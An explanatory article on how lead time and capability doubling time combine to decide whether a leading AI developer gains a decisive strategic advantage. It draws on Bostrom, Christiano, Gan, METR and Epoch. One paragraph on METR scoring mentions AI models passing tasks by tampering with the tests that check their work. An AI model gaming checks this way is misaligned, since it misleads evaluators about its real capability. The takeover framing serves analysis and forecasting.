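# Lead time and capability doubling time: when a head start in AI becomes decisive

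## The claim and where it comes from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), writers use lead time and capability doubling time to judge how much a head start is worth. Lead time is how long the closest rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. Doubling time is how long a stated quantity, such as computing power or economic output, takes to double. Dividing lead time by doubling time gives the lead in doublings, and the claim is that the size of the advantage depends far more on this number than on the lead's length in calendar time. If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead is a quarter of a doubling, and the leader's capability is about 1.2 times the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, and the leader's capability is 64 times the follower's.

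The numbers matter because some people think a large enough gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose term for this outcome is now the usual one, defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a technological and general superiority great enough for "complete world domination". That is well beyond being the richest or best-armed country. Bostrom expected that one project might gain this advantage during the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

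### The many-rivals argument

People who divide lead time by doubling time are usually answering an argument that no single project will win. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased the argument before disputing it. Sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop much as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, with many factions growing at once and acquiring each other's advances through trade and theft. At any moment some rival is only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and rivals can band together against it. (Kokotajlo's own reply is that a few years' lead, or even a few months', might do during a takeoff what thirty years' lead did in slower times.)

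Kokotajlo noted that proponents often cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano gave an early statement of his view in a guest note in Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is so much better that it makes up for the group's smaller numbers. He also argued that the group has a reason to sell or lease its technology, because technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. War weakens that motive, but countries at war form coalitions and share technology within them, until at most a handful of factions remain.

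Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar enterprise, which he noted in the comments is still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

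Grace also doubted the claim because a very capable AI need not be a single actor. If its developer sells copies to many organisations, the copies together might outperform all of humanity, but no owner would dominate the others.

In the comments, Christiano also conceded Bostrom's point that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world did not see them coming. He claimed that AI is no exception to the history of technology "short of rapid changes", so the two disagreed mainly about how fast capabilities would change.

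Continuity supports the many-rivals argument less than it requires, because continuous growth can still be fast. Growth is continuous when it has no jumps, so a capability that doubles every month by rising about 2.3% a day grows continuously. A rival six months behind on the same curve has one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. A rival is "slightly" behind only if capability grows little during the time that separates it from the leader. For this reason, an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA treats speed and continuity as separate factors, as does CeSIA's *Takeoff*.

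Continuous progress guarantees that whoever builds the most advanced system will have built slightly weaker ones first. But those weaker systems may all belong to the same developer. If capability doubles every month, a close rival must trail the leader by only days or weeks, and continuous progress does not guarantee that any project will be that close.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

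The reasoning behind the claim is older than its present form. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future, and he began by comparing two lengths of time: the lag between the leading project and the next, and the duration of the takeoff. His three kinds of takeoff are very far apart. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarises them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (In chapter 5 Bostrom's own wording is looser, and a fast takeoff may last weeks.)

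For the lag he turned to history, and in particular to six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to acquire.

| Technology | Leader (year) | Follower (year) | Lag in months, per Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States (1945) | Soviet Union (1949) | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States (1952) | Soviet Union (1953) | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union (1957) | United States (1958) | 4 |
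| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union (1961) | United States (1961) | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States (1959) | Soviet Union (1960) | 4 |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States (1970) | Soviet Union (1975) | 60 |

The lag listed for the fusion bomb does not match the years beside it. It fits the Soviet test of a two-stage bomb in November 1955 better than the test of a smaller device in 1953, so the length of a lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Bostrom called his figures very approximate and drew from them a typical range of a few months to a few years. The six cases fall into two groups, with three lags of four months or less and three of three years or more.

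From this range he concluded that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, because the first would finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would very probably overlap, and in a moderate one, either outcome would be possible.

Bostrom himself doubted how well missiles and bombs stand in for AI. He thought mathematical inventions, which need no new factories, might be a closer match. His example was public-key cryptography, where academics discovered two central methods in 1976 and 1978 that cryptographers at a British security agency had known since the early 1970s. Large software projects might be closer still, but he found their lags hard to state because developers release software in instalments and rival products rarely do quite the same thing. He thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten lags in future, but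 he expected a minimum lag, since a project that has chosen the weaker of two approaches may need many months to switch even when it can watch its rival closely.

The comparison leaves out a case that Bostrom went on to address, in which two projects are in takeoff at the same time but still come out of it far apart. He pictures two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the leader passes the summit and starts down the far side, the distance between them grows, even though the second cyclist will soon do the same.

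He then gave an example in which a project needs one year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the whole of present-day humanity, and the leader starts six months before the follower. Each project takes nine months to reach what he called the crossover, the point after which the AI itself supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, when the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover.

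Bostrom put the steep part of the curve after the crossover, and he illustrated why with a model in the previous chapter. In that model, AI capability doubles every 18 months while people do most of the work. At the crossover, when the system contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and he calculates that capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The curve is smooth throughout. He offered the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that improvements keep getting easier as the system gets better.

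This is very nearly the modern claim, except that Bostrom measured the lag against the length of the whole takeoff. Doubling time is a more convenient measure, because the length of a takeoff depends on when one decides it starts and stops. It is easy to convert between the two. If a one-year takeoff consisted of ten equal doublings, each would last about five weeks, and a six-month lead would be worth five doublings, or a factor of 32.

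### Christiano's slow takeoff

Bostrom's categories left a good deal vague, and four years later Christiano (2018) proposed a test in *Takeoff speeds* that an economist could apply. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Such a takeoff is slow only in relative terms, since an economy that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year. The most recent doubling of world output in the table that Tom Davidson compiled for his *Takeoff speeds report* took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

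Christiano thought this pattern likely because developers would have very powerful AI before they had incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems would not double output in a year, but they might raise growth to 50%, and he expected the gap between the two stages to last years rather than months or decades. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement was about this earlier stage. He pictured the most advanced AI arriving in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

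A lone winner is unlikely on Christiano's picture because it would have to overpower opponents who already have AI systems almost as good as its own, and comparable growth and military capabilities. Davidson likewise argued that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer developers matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

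His definition doesn't limit how far the leader can get ahead of a follower. Davidson reads it as a statement about the ratio between one doubling time and the next, and reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about two. Output would then double in eight years, then four, then two, then one, which counts as a slow takeoff. If the sequence continued for three more steps, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks, and a developer six months ahead at that point would be roughly four doublings ahead, a factor of 16. Output is also a poor guide to who holds the best systems. A developer could contribute to the four-year doubling by selling last year's model to the whole economy while keeping this year's for itself.

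The test can also fail in the opposite direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts small and accelerates gradually, total output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything. The economic takeoff would then be fast even though AI progress had been slow.

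### What the claim has to assume

To get from "64 times" to a decisive strategic advantage, one needs three premises.

One assumption behind the claim is that the quantity that doubles is also the one that decides contests. At the recent growth rate of world output, a six-month lead amounts to a difference of about 2%. If a quantity doubles every month, the same lead amounts to a factor of 64, but that quantity may be the amount of thinking a developer's AI systems can do, not weapons or goods. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

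The claim also depends on the lead staying the same length in calendar time while doubling speeds up. If the doubling time falls from two years to one month and the lead stays at six months, the capability ratio rises from 1.2 to 64. If the lead shrinks in the same proportion, to about a week, the ratio stays at 1.2. Bostrom noted that followers can copy a leader, which makes it harder for the leader to pull away. But a follower who drops too far back may no longer understand what it would have to copy, like a racing cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front.

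Finally, the claim requires that some number of doublings be enough for a decisive advantage. Bostrom's worked case ends with one project superintelligent and the other not, and he took the decisive advantage to follow without saying how large a ratio it requires. A ratio of 64 may or may not be enough. It would turn Christiano's billion-dollar team into a 64-billion-dollar one, which is still far too small to match the rest of the world, but it would give a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output far more than everyone else combined. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not come to rule the world. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One suggested that it might have bombed Soviet cities and built new weapons faster than the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already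 survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to send its army across the rest of Europe.

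## How lead time and doubling time combine

The 64-fold figure comes from a short formula that is exact under two conditions. Capability has to double at a constant pace, and the follower has to travel the leader's own curve a fixed time behind. Let T be the doubling time and L the lead time, in the same units. The follower stands today where the leader stood L months ago. Since then the leader has completed L/T doublings, and those are the doublings the follower lacks. So:

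capability ratio = 2^(L/T)

### Steady growth

For a lead of six months the formula gives the following values.

| Doubling time | Lead in doublings | Capability ratio | Follower's level as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | 1.19 | 84% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 1 week | 26 | about 67 million | 0.0000015% |

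The capability ratio between leader and follower is two raised to the number of doublings in the lead, so halving the doubling time or doubling the lead squares the ratio. A shorter doubling time also magnifies errors in the estimated lead. If the lead is between five and seven months, a doubling time of 24 months gives a ratio between 1.16 and 1.22, and the uncertainty hardly matters. A doubling time of one month gives a ratio between 32 and 128.

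As long as growth is steady, the ratio stays constant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example that if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times as large. A ratio can be converted into a lead time by multiplying T by the number of doublings in the ratio, but the result is meaningful only if the follower is retracing the leader's path. An eight-fold ratio is three doublings, and the paper has countries doubling their output roughly every 30 years, so the formula would put Britain 90 years behind the United States. British technology is not 90 years behind. The American economy is larger mainly because it has more people, and Britain is not on its way to becoming the United States of today.

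*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economies that compete in advanced AI and differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Sytsma found two regimes across thousands of simulated parameter settings. In one, forces such as the spread of technology shrink the early lead until the economies converge. In the other, feedback between the gaps passes a threshold, and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. A constant gap lies on the border between the two regimes. The case in which both competitors follow the same curve, which is a strong condition, is therefore best treated as a reference point for judging whether a particular lead is shrinking or growing.

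### When the doubling time changes

Arguments about takeoff are mostly about periods in which growth speeds up, for instance because AI has begun to do AI research. T is then different at every moment, and L/T has no single value. The lead in doublings is still well defined, though. It is the number of doublings the leader completed during the last L months. In a short stretch of time du around the moment u, the leader completes du/T(u) doublings, and adding up the stretches gives:

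lead in doublings = ∫ du/T(u), taken from L months ago until now

If T is constant, this reduces to L/T. If T changes, dividing L by today's doubling time is wrong, often by a very large factor.

Take a leader whose doubling time falls overnight from 24 months to one month when its systems reach a certain level. The follower is six months behind and will speed up in the same way when it reaches that level. On the day of the change the ratio is 1.19, because the leader made all its progress of the last six months at the old pace. One month later the ratio is 2.3, after three months it is 8.7, and only after six months does it reach 64. An observer who divided six months by the new doubling time on the first day would have announced a 64-fold advantage when the leader was 19% ahead. (If both developers had sped up on the same date, say because both had bought the same tool, the ratio would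 have stayed at 1.19 throughout.)

Dividing the lead time by the latest doubling time overstates the leader's advantage more as growth accelerates more sharply. To explain accelerating growth, CeSIA describes capabilities that double every month, then every week, then every day. If the leader's last three doublings took a month, a week and a day, and the one before took four months, it has completed slightly more than four doublings in the past six months. A follower six months behind therefore trails by a factor of about 17. Dividing six months by the latest doubling time of one day would instead give 182 doublings, and a ratio with 55 digits.

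### Growth that heads for a finite date

Hyperbolic growth is the standard way to model steady acceleration. In its simplest form, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before the curve's end date. To double its capability, a developer has to use up half of the time it has left, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With 24 months left the next doubling takes 12 months, the one after that six, then three. At the end date the curve goes to infinity, which no real quantity does, so it can only describe the stretch before some limit takes over. (Forethought applies the same curve to whole countries, where a larger economy has an earlier end date.)

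If the leader has τ months left, a follower L months behind has τ + L months left. The capability ratio is (τ + L)/τ, or 1 + L/τ. For a six-month lead, the next table compares this true ratio with the steady formula's predictions, which are based on the time each developer's next doubling will take.

| Leader's months left | True ratio | Leader's next doubling (months) | Ratio predicted from it | Follower's next doubling (months) | Ratio predicted from it |
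|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 12 | 1.41 | 15 | 1.32 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 4,096 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

In the bottom row the leader is seven times as capable as the follower, having made 2.8 doublings in the past six months. Its next doubling will take half a month. Assuming that pace for the whole six months gives 12 doublings, or a ratio of 4,096, which is far too high because the earlier doublings took longer. The follower's pace gives a ratio that is too low, because it leaves out the faster growth the leader has already had. Far from the end date both estimates are too high, because even the follower's next doubling would take it past the leader's present capability and into faster growth.

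Using a different doubling time for the leader doesn't help much. With one month left, the leader's last completed doubling took one month, which predicts a ratio of 64. Its growth rate at that point corresponds to a doubling time of 0.69 months, which predicts about 400. Both are valid measures of how fast the leader's capability is doubling, but neither prediction is close to the actual ratio of seven.

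Once capability doubles every month, a six-month lead gives a factor of 64 only if the doubling time was already one month when the lead began. If growth was accelerating during those six months, the factor is smaller. Suppose growth is hyperbolic, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the leader's next doubling will take one month. The previous two doublings took two months and four months, which add up to the six-month lead, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 4. If each doubling instead takes 71% as long as the last, the factor is about 7.6, and at 84% it is about 15. On the hyperbolic curve, a six-month lead does eventually reach a factor of 64, but only about three days before the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

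Acceleration raises the final ratio between leader and follower, compared with steady growth that covers the same distance in the same time. In the one-year takeoff of ten equal doublings, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 32. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the first takes about six months. The follower has then completed only one doubling when the leader finishes all ten, and the ratio is about 512. This is still lower than the steady formula would give at the leader's latest speed.

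A curve need not run to infinity to show this widening. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the stretch between AI that automates machine-learning engineering, which he puts at 0 on a capability scale, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which he puts at 1. At full speed the stretch takes 18 months, of which the first half of the scale takes about 15 and the second half about three. By his equations, a rival six months behind on the same path trails by 0.06 of the scale when the leader sets out and by 0.71 when it arrives. The lead is six months at both dates. (One cannot turn these gaps into ratios, because the scale has no natural zero and the rival starts below the leader's starting point of 0.)

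Anyone who quotes a single ratio therefore has to say which date it applies to. The safest figure is the factor by which the leader's own capability rose over a period as long as the lead. For a present lead, this can be measured without a doubling time. For a future lead, it requires the whole curve, including its end date. With a six-month lead, a forecaster who puts the end date one month away when it is really two will predict a ratio of 7 instead of 4. If the forecaster used the leader's next doubling time, the same mistake would change the prediction from 64 to 4,096.

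### Growth that hits a ceiling

Growth eventually stops at some limit, which may be physical, economic, or the best that a given stock of chips can do. Suppose both developers face the same limit and grow at full speed until they reach it. The leader reaches it first and stops growing. The follower reaches it one lead time later, and the ratio of their capabilities is then 1.

The table shows how a six-month lead changes after the leader reaches the capability ceiling. In the first case, capability doubled every month until then. In the second, it grew hyperbolically, and the ceiling is the level the leader reaches one month before its capability would have become infinite.

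| Months since the leader reached the ceiling | Ratio after monthly doubling | Ratio after hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 7 |
| 1 | 32 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

If growth was steady, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's halves every month once the leader stops growing, so the leader stays more than ten times as capable for less than three months. If growth was hyperbolic, the ratio falls in a straight line, and a high enough ceiling keeps it large for most of the lead. For example, if the ceiling is the level the leader reaches one day before the end date, the ratio peaks at about 183. It is still about 93 three months later and stays above ten until nine days before the follower reaches the ceiling, because the follower makes most of its progress at the end.

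Real limits are probably softer than this. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, growth starts out exponential and flattens gradually, so the ratio begins to fall well before the leader reaches the ceiling. With a doubling time that starts at one month and a six-month lead, the ratio has dropped from 64 to about 33 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling. Six months later the follower is halfway too and the ratio is just under 2, and after three more months it is 1.12. The return to parity takes somewhat longer than one lead time, but most of the advantage is gone after one lead time.

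A ceiling also limits the peak ratio between leader and follower. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from 24 months to one week when it is only ten doublings below the ceiling. For a six-month lead, the steady formula gives a ratio of 67 million, but the leader reaches the ceiling after ten weeks. The ratio peaks at around 1,100 and is still above 1,000 sixteen weeks later, when the follower speeds up in the same way. Ten weeks after that, the two are level. With a doubling time of one day, the peak would be nearly the same, but the leader would hold it for longer.

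The lead in calendar time thus matters even when the lead in doublings is enormous, because it determines how long the leader has to use its advantage. A ratio of 1,000 that lasts for two weeks may be less useful than a ratio of 10 that lasts for two years if the leader's plans involve building factories or persuading governments. Forethought makes the related point that a country that pulls far ahead and then reaches the limits of technology will see others catch up, unless it has meanwhile turned its temporary lead into a permanent advantage, such as control of the solar system's resources.

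### What a pause costs

If the leader stops for P months while the follower carries on, the lead shrinks from L months to L − P. With steady growth, the leader gives up P/T doublings, and the ratio falls to 2^((L − P)/T). The table starts from a six-month lead. A ratio below 1 means the follower is ahead.

| Doubling time | No pause | 1-month pause | 3-month pause | 6-month pause | 8-month pause |
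|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 month | 64 | 32 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |

A three-month pause uses up half of a six-month lead in every row, but the loss is an eighth of a doubling in the first row and three doublings in the last. A leader that runs at half speed for six months also loses three months of its lead.

Even when growth is accelerating, the timing of a pause makes no difference to the leader's ratio at any later level of capability. On the hyperbolic curve, if a leader with 24 months left pauses for three months, its ratio falls only from 1.25 to 1.13. But its lead is now permanently three months, so when it has one month left its ratio will be 4 instead of 7. If it had waited and paused for three months at that point, its ratio would also have fallen from 7 to 4. An early pause reduces the ratio less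 at first because most of the reduction comes later, when capability doubles faster.

All of this assumes that a pause delays the leader by the length of the pause. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes a case where this is exactly true. After the pause, the lab follows its original path using only the research computing power it would have had on that path, gives the spare capacity to customers, and reaches every later milestone late by the length of the pause. A lab that put the spare capacity into research would recover part of the delay. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab is using it for research. A leader that stops for 36 months and then restarts at full speed finishes in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of 21.6 months.

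The follower may not keep its pace either. Gan splits the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. While the leader moves, the gap stays open and diffusion continues. Once the leader halts, the gap narrows, diffusion adds less each month, and the follower has to rely more on its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the follower's catch-up time is its lag multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. With no diffusion, the multiplier is 1. If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress at the halt, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2.

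Gan's main scenario, which lets research accelerate, gives a similar result. A follower six months behind that got 81% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. A follower that keeps pace through its own research alone needs 6.0 months, the month-for-month case. One with the same six-month lag but as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The 12-month figure is not a strong forecast, because Gan took it from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and fitted the share of diffusion to match. The model does show that the same six-month lag can allow pauses of very different lengths, depending on how the follower has been keeping up.

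The AI Futures Project relies on the same mechanism in its case for American regulation that does not wait for China. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to train their own on and worse algorithms to steal. According to Gan, the group estimates that the lead is four to eight months and that the follower would need roughly 12 months to catch up. The difference between the lead and the catch-up time must be smaller if Chinese developers make more of their progress themselves.

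In Gan's model, a joint pause shortens the lead time even though the capability ratio stays the same. Both sides keep accumulating computing power, so a follower that later broke the agreement would close the same gap faster. The follower that needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause needs 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. For the follower that relies on its own research, the time falls from 6.0 months to 3.3 and then to 1.7.

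## What is supposed to be doubling

Capability has no natural unit, so the number of doublings in a lead depends on the quantity used to measure it. Suppose some quantity X doubles every 12 months. Its square then doubles every six months, and its cube every four. A developer with a six-month lead has 1.41 times the follower's X, 2 times its X² and 2.83 times its X³. All three quantities rank the developers in the same order and put the follower six months behind, but the ratio between them is twice as large for X³ as for X.

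Rescaling does no harm if the threshold for winning changes along with the unit, but it is a mistake to calculate a ratio in one unit and judge it by a threshold from another. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled battles in which every soldier can fire at any enemy, and found that a side's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. If one army has twice as many equally good soldiers as the other, it wins and keeps about 87% of them. A general could call this a twofold advantage in soldiers or a fourfold advantage in strength, and would predict the same result either way.

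A good yardstick therefore needs a true zero, so that "twice as much" means something, and a known connection with who prevails.

### Computing power and algorithms

Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, has a true zero and a physical basis. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Epoch's researchers also estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power language models need for the same result about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

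Computing power contributes about 0.18 doublings a month and better algorithms about 0.125. The rates add, so effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months. A six-month lead then means 2.1 times the computing power, 1.7 times the algorithmic efficiency and 3.6 times the effective compute.

Effective compute comes closer than most measures to something a rival would fear, because a developer can use it to train a better system or run more copies of the one it has. But Epoch's growth rate describes the largest training runs, which grew partly because developers spent more on them. It does not show who owns the most chips. A follower with six-month-old algorithms but twice as many chips would be ahead of the leader in effective compute.

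### METR's time horizon

The best-known doubling time in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is:

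P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at 4.5. A six-month lead corresponds to a factor of 1.8 on the original trend, 2.6 on the trend since 2023, 4.1 on the trend since 2024 and 2.8 on Kokotajlo's estimate.

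The latest horizons are uncertain because METR has been running out of tasks that are long enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 11 to 15 months of progress at the recent pace. Some of that error is common to all models and matters less when comparing two of them, but the error could still easily hide a six-month lead.

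The choice of a 50% success rate also affects the ratio. At 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% and 55 minutes at 80%. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was therefore 1.8 times as long at 50% and 1.3 times as long at 80%. At four months per doubling, that is a lead of three and a half months at 50% or about six weeks at 80%. Someone who wants to know whether an AI can run a factory unattended would presumably care about a success rate well above 80%.

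The scoring of cheating makes a difference too. A model may pass a task by tampering with the test that checks its work, and the evaluator can count that run as a success, count it as a failure or throw it out. On METR's tasks, a rise of about six percentage points in the share that a model completes corresponds to one doubling of its horizon. If a model cheated on 6% of the tasks, the decision to count those runs as successes would roughly double its horizon, which is worth three or four months of apparent progress. (The curve can also react in odd ways. If one rescored every short task that Opus 4.6 failed as a success, its horizon would fall by about a quarter, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50% sooner.)

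ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's fit treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring here, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out of the capability ratio. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and this bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test, could change the doubling time.

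In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks are for AI, using 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal numbers of doublings need not represent equal amounts of progress.

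The larger question is whether the horizon measures anything that would help a developer against its rivals. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it greatly overstates what AI does in real research. On his reading of company data, models reach 80% success only on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) gave figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant discount would not affect the ratio between two developers' horizons. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, and a longer doubling time shrinks that ratio.

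In the same company's data, the horizon seems to grow faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

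*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with automatic checks still looked exponential, but models remained weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. A contest between companies or countries would involve many decisions that nobody can check automatically, so a time horizon four times as long is probably a smaller advantage than it sounds.

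### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

It then fits C, D and the slope α to all the scores at once. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or 15 on an earlier Epoch estimate. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At these rates, a six-month lead is worth about seven or eight points.

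This does not give a doubling time, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current scale, so a model seven points ahead would score 4.7% higher. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and on that scale the same gap would be a different percentage. Neither percentage is meaningful, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The formula gives a ratio for any single benchmark, because a seven-point lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(7α), but α differs between benchmarks.

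One can convert a gap in index points to a ratio by using another measure. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so seven points would correspond to a factor of 2.6. That figure has all the limits of the time horizon. The index is better for measuring lead time, because one can divide a gap in points by the yearly rise. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user did this for several of Anthropic's models, whose scores on the company's version of the index were rising by about 29 points a year. A gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points came to three weeks.

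Even for this purpose, the index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Many benchmarks published since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, skills that developers have also trained their newest models in. Some of the index's faster rise since then may come from the choice of tests.

### The speed of AI research

Another candidate is the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks of access to the company, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of Epoch's index has risen 1.9 times as steeply since October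 2025 as before. A ratio of slopes does not depend on the scale's arbitrary zero, but it still assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom.

This quantity has no doubling time yet, because METR compared only two periods, which is too few to establish a trend. A lead can still be converted into years of progress at the old pace. At twice that pace, a six-month lead contains what used to be a year of progress.

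The estimate could well be too high or too low. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and dprkay found that the data also fit well with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

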